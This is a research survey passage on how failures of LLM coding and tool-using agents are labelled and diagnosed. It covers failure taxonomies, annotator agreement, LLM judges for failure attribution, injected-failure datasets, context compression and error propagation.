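### How a failure begins and develops

A single label for a whole run doesn't record when the trouble started or how long it stayed hidden. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,794 runs of command-line coding agents on Terminal-Bench, of which 1,184 failed. For each failed run, annotators recorded the decisive error, the "lock-in" point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble.

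In one run, the agent tried to change into a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6 it was committed to building a website in the wrong place, and the first error message appeared at step 23. Across all failed runs, the median decisive error came at step 7, lock-in at step 12 and the first visible sign at step 16, in runs with a median length of 27 steps. The median gap between the decisive error and lock-in was only one step, but their medians are five steps apart because a minority of runs had much longer gaps. Lock-in means only that the agent did not recover in that run, as Zhao and colleagues did not restart runs from that point to see whether it could have.

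They sorted the decisive errors into nine causes. The most common were acting on an unverified assumption (30.7%), lacking knowledge (24.0%) and neglecting a stated requirement (14.9%). Repetition isn't on the list because they treat it as something agents do after a run has gone wrong. It was the dominant behaviour after lock-in in 15% of the failed runs and accounted for 29% of the wasted steps. On this view, "loop" would be a poor explanation of why a run failed, even where loops use up most of the agent's turns.

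In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) also examine evidence that agents had but didn't use. For each of 95 failed runs, they recorded where the error entered, how it spread, whether anything in the trajectory contradicted it, and how the agents responded. In 68 runs, contradicting evidence appeared before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven of them. The language model Claude annotated the runs, and Wang and colleagues have no measure of how well its annotations agree with human judgments.

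Wang and colleagues compared 88 of the failure origins Claude identified with the decisive steps that human annotators had marked in Who&When. The two matched in 40 runs. Claude's origin was later in 11 runs and earlier in 37, usually because a plan contained the wrong assumption before an agent acted on it. Some differences are expected, because Wang and colleagues looked for the earliest deviation that led to the failure, while the annotators looked for the step whose correction would have prevented it.

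The same runs show that a symptom may reveal little about its origin. Wang and colleagues gave the MAST label "incorrect verification" to 44 runs in which an agent approved something it should have rejected. Sixteen began with a bad decision, 16 with a made-up fact, six with a garbled handover between agents, four with a misread result and two with a faulty task description. A better checker might help in all of these cases, but it would need to check different things depending on the origin.

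They also found that 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in Who&When ended when the model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator. In 25 of them, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Barke and colleagues drew their 44 Magentic-One runs from the same dataset, so the filter must have stopped at least 12 of theirs, but they labelled only nine "guardrails triggered". This is consistent with their rule, which gives priority to an earlier unrecovered error over whatever stopped the run. A count of critical failures therefore understates how often the filter intervened.

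### Where separate taxonomies agree

Albayaydh and colleagues reviewed 27 papers, listed more than sixty named failure categories, and merged them into six clusters: tool calls, planning, long tasks, coordination between agents, safety, and the validity of benchmarks. They argue that overlap between independently built lists is better evidence for a taxonomy than one team's internal consistency. The overlap is clearest for tool calls, where separate teams distinguish wrong tools, wrong arguments, and misread outputs in much the same way.

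The argument is reasonable, but Albayaydh and colleagues judged the overlap themselves, and some of their matches are loose. For example, they partly map MAST's verification failures onto the benchmark validity cluster, although an agent failing to check its own work is a different problem from a benchmark giving misleading scores. They acknowledge that another team might draw the boundaries differently.

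Categories with similar names can also cover quite different groups of runs. Misread tool output is the largest category in AgentRx, at 31% of the runs, but Zhao and colleagues attribute only 4.4% of decisive errors to it. The two studies differ in their agents and tasks, and also in where they draw the lines between categories. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, an agent sees the message "sudo: not found", which means that a program is missing, and concludes that it lacks permission to do the task. They classify this as a false premise, but under AgentRx's checklist it could just as well be a misinterpretation of tool output, because the agent's reasoning contradicts a result it has received.

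### What close agreement proves

High agreement shows that trained people can apply the definitions consistently. Without that consistency, the frequency of each failure type would depend on who did the labelling. High agreement doesn't show that the categories are the right ones, though. Two people would agree perfectly on whether each trajectory has an odd or even number of steps, but those labels would be useless for classifying failures.

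Annotators agree most easily on what they can see in the record. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), two people sorted 30 mistakes made by automatic judges into seven categories and agreed on 29. The paper attributes this agreement to definitions based on concrete, observable behaviour. Annotators can see that a login was rejected, but they often can't see why the agent used the wrong password. A team that keeps only the categories its annotators agree on may therefore end up with a taxonomy that reliably identifies visible errors but leaves out their causes.

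Teams also work to increase agreement between annotators. Cemri and colleagues revised their definitions over three rounds and reached a kappa of 0.88. They then tested the taxonomy on systems they had not used to build it and got 0.79, which is the better guide to how it would perform elsewhere. For *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), experts needed five rounds to reach 0.85. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), the final labels are unanimous because the annotators discussed each run until they agreed. Before discussion, their agreement on the step where the failure began was 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa.

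Dropping difficult cases has the same effect. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) annotated 110 runs from a coding benchmark and kept the 86 in which at least two of three annotators chose the same critical step. Its agreement figures for that benchmark cover only those 86. The excluded runs may be the ones where failure has no single starting point, which matters for a taxonomy that assumes one.

Annotators can also agree because they start from the same suggestion. Zhao and colleagues report kappas between 0.78 and 0.94, but both of their annotators worked from a draft by Claude Opus 4.6. If the draft was plausible but wrong, both may have accepted it. A list of categories can raise agreement in a similar way. Mazaheri and Mazaheri had eight language models diagnose 400 short synthetic trajectories, with and without the list of possible labels. The models' agreement with the intended labels was 15 to 40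 percentage points lower without the list. Some of the drop may come from translating free-form answers back into categories, and people may depend on the list less than models do. Still, when annotators choose from a fixed list, some of their agreement probably comes from the list itself.

Labeling successful runs as well as failed ones can show whether a problem is more common in failures, which agreement between annotators can't show. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies MAST to both kinds of run. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification appeared in 66% of the failed runs and 14% of the successful ones, so it was associated with failure. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%. Annotators who read only that model's failed runs could have agreed on almost every label and still missed that half of its successful runs had the same problem.

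Zhao and colleagues found errors in 71% of successful runs too. Successful and failed runs differed most in how agents responded to errors. Before lock-in, agents responded to at least one error signal in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed ones. Yet "ignored signal" accounts for only 4.1% of the decisive errors in their taxonomy, because they label each run by how the trouble started.

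## Labelling trajectories automatically

Barke and colleagues needed 20 minutes or more to read one trajectory, so a team with thousands of failed runs has to automate the labelling. The cheapest method applies fixed rules to the log, which gives consistent labels, but these mostly describe how a run ended. An LLM judge can also identify causes, and it can be given the results of automatic checks to help. Even with these checks, the best set-ups that Barke and colleagues tested matched the human category in only 46% to 66% of runs, depending on the kind of agent. Error rates this high can badly distort a chart of failure categories, especially the rarest ones.

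### Fixed rules over the log

*WORLDBENCH* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,600 office tasks in seven languages. The agents edit spreadsheets and documents, send emails and manage calendars. A run succeeds if the final files pass the task's checks and every file outside the task is unchanged, byte for byte.

Each failed run gets one of five labels: wrong output, collateral edit (a change to a file outside the task), iteration-cap hit (the agent used all 30 steps), malformed loop, or execution error. A program can test most of these conditions. It compares files before and after the run, counts steps, and stops an agent that repeats one action five times in a row. It counts an action as malformed if the reply still contains no JSON, the structured format the environment expects, after a reminder. The main exception is wrong output in emails and notes, where an LLM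 judge decides whether the text is acceptable.

The same log always gets the same label, but the label may not explain why the agent failed. Reaching the step limit is the largest failure category for the smallest models and accounts for 43% of EuroLLM-9B's failures. When Ranaldi and colleagues raised the limit from 30 steps to 50, that model's success rate rose only from 10.8% to 11.9%, so running out of steps was rarely the real problem.

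The counts also depend on which label is used when several fit. EuroLLM-9B hit the cap on 58% of all tasks and succeeded on 10.8%, so at least 47% of its tasks were failures that hit the cap. That is at least 53% of its failures, but only 43% of its failures have the label for hitting the cap. The remaining failures that hit the cap must have another label, and Ranaldi and colleagues don't say how they set the priority.

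They also read 400 failed runs and found six quite different patterns:

| Pattern | Share of failures read |
|---|---|
| Edited a file with a name similar to the right one | 24.6% |
| Reread the same files without acting | 19.1% |
| Used a broad shell command that touched other files | 17.8% |
| Wrote dates or numbers in another country's format | 15.2% |
| Stopped after finishing only part of the task | 13.7% |
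| Sent a malformed or incomplete action | 9.6% |

The rules would presumably put both the first and third patterns under collateral edit, although a developer would fix them differently. A date in the wrong format would count as wrong output, along with every other mistake in a file's contents.

Researchers can also use rules to find the point where a run went wrong. *CoTrace* (2026), which prepares training data for command-line agents, searches for the earliest error that the agent did not recover from. The agent counts as having recovered from a failed command if a later command of the same family succeeds. This test is easy to compute but can mislead. For example, an agent that fails to install one package and later installs a different one might seem to have recovered.

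Each rule in *CoTrace* has a fixed confidence value, and the system sets aside any run that scores below 0.6. A run that uses up its steps without an error message gets 0.45, so *CoTrace* treats it as unclear, whereas WorldBench has a category for such runs. Setting runs aside is more cautious, but it can leave many without a label. *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) reports an audit of 50 unsuccessful runs on web tasks. Nine were failures of the parser or interface, four had incomplete records, and the labels available for the other 37 were too coarse to establish what had gone wrong.

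### A judge that reads the whole run

The usual test for LLM judges is Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems in which people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), which introduced it, reports that the best method found the right agent in 53.5% of runs and the exact step in 14.2%. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the accuracy of reasoning models is generally below 10%.

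A judge model's accuracy depends heavily on how it reads the run. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 on the 58 Magentic-One runs in Who&When. The model found the exact step where the error occurred in 3% of runs when given each run as a single text, and in 24% when it went through the run step by step.

Judges also do poorly at naming the kind of failure. Bi and colleagues built AgentErrata, a set of 303 failed runs spread roughly evenly over ten categories of failure. Given a run and the list of categories, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 chose the right category 18% to 21% of the time, while random guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

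Some of these "errors" may be sound diagnoses that differ from the reference label. Wang and colleagues report that, of the 25 Who&When runs that ended with a content-filter stop and an answer no agent wrote, human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21. A judge that traced the failure to the filter would be marked wrong.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) scores a judge without reference labels. The judge reads a failed run, picks a step and proposes a different action. A program restores the environment to that point, carries out the new action, and lets the original agent continue five times. It then repeats this with the agent's original action, because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second try without help. The judge's score is the difference between the two success rates.

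They tested 13 recent models on 62 failed runs averaging 66 steps. Grok 4.7 scored highest, at 51.3 percentage points, and five of the runs were not repaired by any model. The differences between models were too small to rank them. The results suggest that current judges are much better at interpreting long runs than the 2025 figures imply. However, a useful repair doesn't have to be at the earliest error, and the test doesn't require models to assign the failure to a category.

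### A judge with checked evidence

Barke and colleagues' system, AgentRx, gives the judge a list of specific violations to consider along with the run. It works as follows:

1. A converter puts the log into a common format, with numbered steps that record the agent, the tool and the text.
2. A language model reads the tool schemas and any policy the agent has to follow, and writes constraints that apply to every run.
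3. At each step, the model writes further constraints based on the task and the earlier results.
4. For each constraint, the system checks a guard, a condition that determines whether the constraint applies at this step. If it does, either a short program or a language model tests it.
5. The system logs each violation with the step number and the evidence.
6. The judge receives the task, the run and the violation log. It chooses the first step where the evidence is enough to explain the failure, and assigns a category. It can disregard violations that seem irrelevant.

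For a constraint *C* at step *k*, the evaluation is

EVAL_C(*k*) = (SKIP, ∅) if *G*_C(*T*≤ₖ, *s*ₖ) = 0

EVAL_C(*k*) = (Φ_C(*T*≤ₖ, *s*ₖ), *e*) otherwise

Here *s*ₖ is the current step, *T*≤ₖ is the run up to and including it, *G*_C is the guard, and *e* is the evidence. The test Φ_C returns SAT if the constraint holds and VIOL if it doesn't. Only VIOL results go into the log.

In one τ-bench run, the agent looks up a product and tells the customer that 11 T-shirt options are available. AgentRx generates a constraint requiring this number to match the tool's result. The guard holds at step 7 because the agent's message mentions T-shirts. The test extracts the 11, finds the latest `get_product_details` result, and counts the variants marked as available. If it counted 10, the test would return VIOL and alert the judge to a miscount at step 7 that it might otherwise have missed.

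These generated tests can be fragile. If the message has no number directly before the word "available", this test uses the first number it finds, which could be a price. A language model checks conditions that are hard to program. For example, the agent must describe a change to an order and get the customer's agreement before making it. The checker reports a violation only if the evidence is clear, so doubtful cases pass.

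### How accurate AgentRx is

The table compares a plain GPT-5 judge with AgentRx on Barke and colleagues' 170 runs. All values are percentages of runs. "Log and checklist" is a single variant in which the judge gets the violation log and the annotators' checklist, whereas the headline figures use the best variant for each measure.

| Agent runs | Step: plain | Step: log and checklist | Step: headline | Category: plain | Category: log and checklist | Category: headline |
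|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (39) | 29.9 | 39.3 | 42.7 | 30.8 | 47.0 | 47.0 |
| Flash (42) | 80.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 | 58.7 | 59.5 | 65.9 |
| Magentic-One (44) | 32.6 | 35.6 | 36.4 | 35.6 | 42.4 | 46.2 |
| Held-out runs (45) | 51.9 | 61.5 | 61.5 | 46.7 | 59.3 | 59.3 |

The violation log helps most on τ-bench and the held-out runs. On τ-bench, step accuracy rises from 29.9% to 42.7%, which is five more correct runs out of 39. No single variant achieved both headline figures. Step accuracy on Flash is high for every method, probably because half of its runs have three steps or fewer. The headline figure for Flash comes from a variant with the checklist but no violation log. Over all 170 runs, the log-and-checklist variant gets the category right about 52% of the time, compared with about 43% for the plain judge.

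The benefit also depends on the model. With OpenAI's o3 as judge, the log and checklist raised category accuracy on τ-bench from 32.5% to 41.0% but lowered it from 52.6% to 46.7% on the held-out runs. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 6 to 9 points on τ-bench and Flash and showed no clear change elsewhere.

A plain judgement costs $0.05 per run, and AgentRx costs $0.18 when it writes all the constraints at once. Labelling 163 failures would therefore cost about $8 with plain judgements or $29 with AgentRx, far less than paying someone to read for 60 hours. Most of the τ-bench gains in the table come from a version of AgentRx that writes constraints at every step. Barke and colleagues don't give that version's cost, but it must make many more model calls.

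The evidence can mislead the judge. In a Flash run, a database query failed because the agent couldn't reach the server, so the right label was system failure. But most of the logged violations concerned the form of the query and the choice of cluster, which pointed to the wrong kind of failure. In an optional stage, a model removes doubtful constraints before the judge sees the results.

In a Magentic-One run, the orchestrator planned as though it had downloaded a PDF when it had not. The correct label was "invented information", but the judge chose "guardrails triggered" after the violation log highlighted a content-filter block at step 51, much later in the run. Pruning false alarms from the log would not help, because the block was a real violation. The system would have to work out which violations caused the others.

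### Behavioural abstractions

Bi and colleagues' system, AgentScope, turns the run into a graph before the judge reads it. Each step is a node, and the links show which steps depend on which. A language model summarises each step under fixed headings covering its purpose and context, its reasoning and action, and any signs of confidence or completion.

AgentScope then checks the graph for each of ten failure modes. Every mode has a "neural invariant", a logical condition in which a language model decides the parts that ordinary code can't. For example, an action mismatch exists if an action node's tool or arguments don't fit the purpose of the reasoning node before it, and a separate model call decides whether they fit. AgentScope keeps all violations as candidates, and a final judge selects the one that best explains the bad outcome.

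On AgentErrata, AgentScope raised category accuracy from the plain judge's 18–21% to 42–46%, and exact-step accuracy from 2–4% to 28–31%. But Bi and colleagues created these failures by injecting errors from the same ten categories that AgentScope checks for, so the test suits their system unusually well. On Who&When, AgentScope beat the step-by-step judge when both used GPT-4o but did no better when both used GPT-5.1. Bi and colleagues attribute this to the fact that Who&When usually marks the first mistake, while AgentScope looks for the most consequential one.

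Checking each failure mode separately also takes time. Labelling a four-step run took about 25 seconds and seven model calls, and labelling a 120-step run took about 750 seconds and 242 calls. The search for loops was the slowest check because it compares pairs of segments, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of segments.

### Who&When Pro and injected failures

Human labels are slow to produce and open to dispute, so some teams create failures whose cause they already know. *Who&When Pro* (2026) does this for 12,326 runs. Its pipeline replays a successful run exactly up to some step and then injects an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the dataset, the pipeline keeps only the runs that fail after the injection, and the labels cover 18 kinds of error across 15 agent frameworks. Since the original run succeeded, the injected error almost certainly caused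 the failure.

In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) used 311 runs from *Who&When Pro*, in which an agent plays a text game, to test whether language models can attribute agent failures. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found the exact step of the error in 56% to 59% of the runs. These results are far better than those on the original Who&When, but the injected errors are surprisingly easy to spot.

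Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier on word frequencies. It scores each step without access to the task or any other step, and it found the error in all 311 runs. In one run, the agent writes that a book is ready to be placed before it has found the book. A reader would have to compare this step with an earlier one to know that the statement is false. The classifier can't make that comparison, so it must have used something in the wording, perhaps a trace left by injecting the error. An even simpler rule, which picks the last step with any written reasoning, was right in 310 runs, because in this game the agent's reasoning stops after the injected error.

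The three judges didn't seem to rely on where the reasoning stopped. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, GPT-4.1 lost 4 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9. Models they had fine-tuned on these labels did rely on it, scoring almost 100% on the original runs but losing 31 to 99 points on the altered ones. A team that trains its own judge on injected failures could therefore end up with a useless judge despite an excellent score.

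The judges depended heavily on what the agent wrote about its own reasoning. Without that text, the accuracy of all three fell by 42 to 46 points. Some small agents produce tool calls with little or no explanation, and judges may do much worse on their runs.

Results on injected failures also don't carry over well to natural ones. On another dataset, AFTraj, a word classifier that read one turn at a time found the first error in 66% of the injected failures but only 20% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found it in 48% of the injected failures and 55% of the natural ones. The two methods tied at 50.3% overall because of the dataset's mix of injected and natural failures.

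### What these error rates do to a bar chart

Suppose a study has 163 failures and nine categories, and its judge picks the right category 47% of the time, as AgentRx did on τ-bench. Suppose also that the judge's mistakes are spread evenly over the other eight categories. Each failure then has a 6.6% chance of being put in any particular wrong category. The table shows the expected number of labels for a common, a medium and a rare category.

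| True failures | Correct labels | Labels from other categories | Height of the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 (30%) | 23.0 | 7.6 | 30.6 (19%) |
| 16 (10%) | 7.5 | 9.7 | 17.3 (11%) |
| 3 (2%) | 1.4 | 10.6 | 12.0 (7%) |

The common category is 16 times as large as the rare one but looks only two and a half times as large. Nearly nine in ten of the rare category's labels are wrong, so a developer who opened those runs to study the problem would mostly find something else. If a category's true share falls by 10 percentage points, its bar falls by only about four.

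If the error rates are known, they can be used to correct the chart. Let *s* be the chance that the judge recognises a true case, *f* the chance that it applies the label wrongly, and *q* the share that the chart shows. The true share is then

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

GPT-4o's labels for Qwen3-8B put loops at 1.8%. With *s* = 0.47 and *f* = 0.066, that figure would imply a negative number of loops, so the errors in that study can't have been both this large and this even across categories. Nobody measured them, so the three labelled loops could mean either that loop failures were very rare or that the judge missed most of them.

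Real judges make more mistakes on some categories than on others. On τ-bench, given the log and checklist, AgentRx's judge correctly labelled every misread tool output and two thirds of the departures from instructions, but none of the failures caused by missing information. Missing information was the largest category in the human labels, with 13 of the 39 runs, so a chart of the judge's labels would have shown either no runs in that category or only the wrong ones. The judge also scored zero on invented information and unsupported requests, but these had only one and two runs, too few to estimate an error rate.

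Measuring errors on rare categories takes a lot of hand labelling. If a category makes up 2% of failures, a team would have to label about 1,000 runs to find 20 examples, which would take nearly 370 hours at Barke and colleagues' pace. Without such labels, the 7.6% of MAST runs that AgentRx put in categories MAST lacks are hard to interpret. The judge chose the wrong category for about 40% of the held-out runs, most of which came from the same collection, so these errors alone could account for the 7.6%.

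### Why human agreement does not carry over to a judge

The judge agreed with the human labels on 47% of the τ-bench runs, which would be a kappa of about 0.3 if it used each label as often as the annotators did. Barke and colleagues' annotators had a mean kappa of 0.89 with the same nine categories, so a judge may apply the same definitions quite differently from human annotators.

The annotators knew the categories well because they had developed them. The checklist gives the judge some of that knowledge in writing, but by itself it didn't improve category accuracy on τ-bench, which was 29.9% with the checklist and 30.8% without it. On the other three groups of runs, it added 1.5 to 5 points.

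The annotators also seem to have had information that the judge lacked. In one τ-bench run, the task didn't specify which of several black lamps the customer wanted. The annotators noted that the agent therefore couldn't match the "ground truth actions", the list of correct actions that comes with the task. Barke and colleagues don't include this list among the judge's inputs. This may partly explain why the judge never identified missing information as the cause.

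LLM judges can agree well with people on narrower questions. Ranaldi and colleagues gave three models yes-or-no questions about whether an email or note met a set of written criteria, and compared the answers with human judgements on 400 items. Kappas ranged from 0.76 to 0.81. Choosing one cause from nine for a run of 30 or more steps is much harder, because the judge has to find the error, decide whether the agent recovered from it, and rule out eight other explanations.

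## Losing track of state

State loss occurs when an agent fails to act on a fact it has already obtained about the task or environment. The fact may be missing from the model's input because the scaffold cut or summarised the history, or it may be present but have no effect on what the model does. The agent may also base later steps on an error, such as treating a failed action as successful. Most failure labels don't separate these causes, although a longer context would directly fix only the first.

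### Missing facts, unused facts and false beliefs

Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel an order for a kettle and buy a different one. At step 3, the shop's app returns the order ID, `K-48213`. The agent then compares kettles for a dozen steps before it goes back to the order. State loss could take any of these forms:

| Cause | What the agent does | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | It tries to cancel an order with a made-up ID | The scaffold had removed step 3, so the real ID was not in the model's input |
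| Unused fact | It cancels another order | The real ID was in the input at that step |
| False belief | The app replies that the order has already shipped, but the agent writes "order cancelled" and buys the second kettle | An earlier result contradicts the agent's statement, and later calls depend on the statement |

An annotator can often spot a false belief by comparing the agent's statements with the tool results. It is harder to tell whether a fact was missing from the model's input or was there but unused. A trajectory usually contains every message, including those that the scaffold later removed from the input. Unless the log also stores the exact input for each step, an annotator who sees an ID at step 3 can't tell whether the model still had it at step 16. For the same reason, it is hard to explain why Qwen3-8B lost access tokens in AppWorld.

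The causes can also combine. If a summary omits the app's error message and records the order as cancelled, the missing message leads the agent to believe wrongly that the order was cancelled.

### How a scaffold shortens the history

Context compression means shortening a run's history so that it fits a token limit. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, describe it as a rule that the scaffold applies after every step. Let *z̄*ₜ₊₁ be the model's last input with the newest action and result added, and let *B* be the limit. The next input is

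*z*ₜ₊₁ = *z̄*ₜ₊₁ if |*z̄*ₜ₊₁| ≤ *B*

*z*ₜ₊₁ = *C*(*z̄*ₜ₊₁; *B*) otherwise

where *C* is the compressor. Its output replaces the older history and becomes part of the input to the next compression. If the first summary leaves out an ID, later summaries can't restore it unless the agent fetches it again.

Truncation deletes text and leaves the rest unchanged. The version that Min and colleagues tested drops the oldest turns first but always keeps the standing instructions, the task and the latest turn. Another method, LLMLingua-2, uses a small classifier to delete individual tokens throughout the history. A scaffold can also hide old tool results and keep the rest. Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) found in *The Complexity Trap* that this was as efficient as summarising with a language model.

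In summarisation, a language model rewrites the older turns as a short report, often under fixed headings such as goal, progress and next steps. A summary can keep a fact from the second turn for the whole run, but only as the summariser states it.

Summarizing works better for the gist of a task than for exact strings. The instruction "Refuse every payment request from a roommate" can be reworded without changing its meaning, and the agent can often fill in a missing detail from the rest of the summary. An access token must be copied exactly, because the app will reject it if one character is wrong, and the model can't reconstruct it from the rest of the summary.

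Some summarisers are told to remove passwords and tokens. The prompt in Hermes Agent, an open-source agent framework, tells the summariser to replace them with "REDACTED". This is sensible for security, but the agent then has to log in again unless its program has kept the token in a variable. One of the two guidelines in Kang and colleagues' ACON tells the summariser to shorten long tokens to a placeholder unless the agent needs them word for word. Min and colleagues' TRACE prompt tells the summariser to copy exact values, including unexpired tokens, amounts and file paths.

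They compared these methods on AppWorld's 168 normal test tasks with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The figures are success rates averaged over two runs.

| History available to the agent | MiniMax-M3 | Kimi-K2.7-Code |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 85.7% | 82.7% |
| Truncated, oldest turns removed | 63.7% | 58.3% |
| LLMLingua-2 | 68.2% | 35.7% |
| OpenClaw summary | 71.4% | 46.1% |
| Hermes summary, credentials removed | 65.2% | 37.8% |
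| ACON summary, tokens kept | 62.5% | 40.2% |
| ACON summary, long tokens shortened | 62.2% | 42.9% |
| TRACE summary, exact values kept | 77.1% | 84.5% |

TRACE did best among the compressed versions. Keeping exact strings can't fully explain this, because the two ACON guidelines scored about the same even though only one keeps tokens. That guideline also suggests reminding the agent that its memory resets and that it must recreate its variables. Variables persist in AppWorld's Python session, so this reminder would mislead the agent. When a language model revised the prompt for TRACE, Min and colleagues showed it the agent's standing instructions to prevent such contradictions.

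### What happens after a compression

Success rates don't show which compression hurt performance, so in the same study Min and colleagues examined 590 individual compressions in AppWorld. For each one, they restored the apps to their state at that moment and let MiniMax-M3 continue for up to five actions, sometimes with the history from just before the compression and sometimes with the new summary. With the summary, the agent's first action produced 0.108 more errors on average, or about one extra error for every nine compressions. The agent also repeated more of its earlier calls, mostly from the second action onwards. This is consistent with the agent first hitting an error because information is missing and then fetching that information again.

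Summaries also weakened the effect of recent events. Min and colleagues sampled the agent's next call 24 times under different versions of the history and measured how much its choices differed from those it made with the full history. On a scale from 0 to 1, the difference was 0.149 when the history kept the latest turns word for word after the previous summary, 0.233 when a new summary incorporated them, and 0.289 when they were left out. By this measure, the new summary kept only about 40% of the effect of the latest turns.

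An agent that loses track of state may not stop when it has finished. At points where the original run was about to end, with a limit of about 2,000 tokens, the agent ended the task in 44.6% of samples when given a summary of the history, 66.6% with the full history, and 77.2% with a truncated history. Truncation leaves the last few turns unchanged, which probably helps the agent detect that the task is complete. Min and colleagues could not fully determine whether the summaries omitted facts, distorted them, or included them in a form the agent failed to use.

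A month later, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*, followed such continuations to the end of the task. For each compression, they defined the loss *H* as

*H* = *Q*(history before compression) − *Q*(summary)

where *Q* is the chance of success if the agent continues from that point without any further compression. Under this definition, the losses add up exactly. The expected sum of *H* over all the compressions in a run equals the difference in success rate between an agent with its full history and one with repeated compression.

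They estimated *H* for 197 compressions, with nine continuations from each version of the history:

| Effect of the compression | Number out of 197 |
|---|---|
| Lengthened the rest of the run | 151 |
| Added more than five steps | 12 |
| Reduced the chance of success | 47 |
| Reduced it by more than 50 percentage points | 11 |

Most compressions therefore made a little extra work for the agent, and a few did serious damage. Some of the 47 reductions are probably due to chance, because each version had only nine continuations. Runs that succeeded anyway accounted for 27 of the reductions, so checking only failed runs for bad summaries would have missed more than half.

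In AppWorld, an agent that loses a fact can usually recover by looking it up again. With GPT-5.6 Luna, truncating the history raised the average run from 12.1 steps to 30.0 and cut the success rate from 84.1% to 53.2%. A summary prompt revised based on the most harmful compressions restored the success rate to 84.7%, with 16.6 steps per run. On τ²-bench's retail tasks, the revised prompt reached 80.8%, below the 85.8% achieved with the full history.

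### Plans that stay in the input

Unused facts are difficult to study because the log shows what was in the input but not whether it affected the model. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, looked for such effects inside the model. Their agent, Llama 3.1 70B, did household chores in a text game called ALFWorld and had to write a plan before its second action. They then fed the same run back to the model with the plan and the request for it removed, and compared the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes from its input. Their measure is

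contrast = 1 − cos(*h*_A, *h*_B)

where *h*_A is the hidden state with the plan and *h*_B the one without it. Zero means that the two point in the same direction.

Over 80 tasks, the average contrast fell from 0.453 at the first action after the plan to 0.110 at the second. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar drop over 20 tasks, from 0.382 to 0.068. An earlier version of the paper, *Plans Don't Persist* (2026), presented the results as evidence that agents depend on the plan's text instead of maintaining the plan themselves.

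The revised version is rightly more cautious. After planning, the agent repeats parts of the plan in its reasoning, and this reasoning also appears in the input without the plan. The two inputs may therefore become more alike even if the plan still matters. The contrast between them also doesn't always shrink, since it grew over time in a small test with Qwen3-32B.

Mehta and Datta also removed history during real runs, with 150 runs for each method:

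| What the agent kept | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full history | 56.7% |
| Instructions and the last four messages | 22.0% |
| The same, plus the plan | 20.7% |
| The same, plus occasional reminders of the plan | 24.7% |

Keeping the plan made almost no difference, so the agent must have needed something else, perhaps where it had found objects or which steps it had completed. Mehta and Datta no longer have the results for individual tasks, so they give no margins of error. The three shortened versions differ by at most six runs, but the gap between them and the full history is unlikely to be due to chance.

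### How an early error spreads

An agent that is wrong about the current state of a task can carry out the rest of it correctly and still get the wrong result. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) measured this with chains of one to eight tool calls. Each tool takes a whole number and returns another, using constants that the model never sees. The agent passes each result to the next tool, and the right tool depends on whether the number is even or odd, so one wrong choice changes every number that follows.

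They scored each call under two conditions. In one, the history contains the correct earlier calls, whatever the model would have done. In the other, the model works from its own history, including its mistakes. If *p* is the share of correct calls with the corrected history and *g* the share with the model's own, the loss from earlier errors is

*L* = 1 − *g*/*p*

The table gives the results for the two small models with the most data.

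| Model and chain length | Corrected history | Own history | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 1 call | 70.0% | 70.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 2 calls | 69.2% | 59.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 4 calls | 60.0% | 36.5% | 39.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 6 calls | 57.2% | 17.9% | 68.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8 calls | 54.3% | 17.4% | 68.0% |
| ALLaM 2 7B, 1 call | 53.3% | 53.3% | 0% |
| ALLaM 2 7B, 2 calls | 38.3% | 35.0% | 8.7% |
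| ALLaM 2 7B, 4 calls | 42.7% | 20.8% | 51.4% |
| ALLaM 2 7B, 6 calls | 47.5% | 15.0% | 68.4% |

In six-call chains, both models lost more than two thirds of their accuracy to their own earlier mistakes. Larger models made few errors on these tasks, and Qwen3.6-27B made none in 298 calls. Llama 3.3 70B lost 19% in six-call chains but had no measurable loss in four-call chains. Six of its seven errors in the four-call chains came at the last call, so they could not affect later calls.

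The scoring rule accounts for much of the loss. Suppose the right tool would return 40,321, but the agent picks the other tool and gets 77,208. If it then passes 77,208 to the right tool for that number, the call is still marked wrong because the correct input was 40,321. The agent can get back to the correct numbers only by luck, because it doesn't have the constants that produce them. None of the 869 calls that followed an earlier error counted as correct.

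Noorain and colleagues had planned to estimate two further quantities, the severity of an earlier error and the rate at which agents recover from one. In their model, accuracy after an error is (1 − π)*p*, where π is the severity. Since no call after an error can count as correct, π has to be 1 and the recovery rate 0, however the agent behaves. The accuracy at call *t* is then simply the chance that every call so far was right:

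*g*ₜ = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₜ

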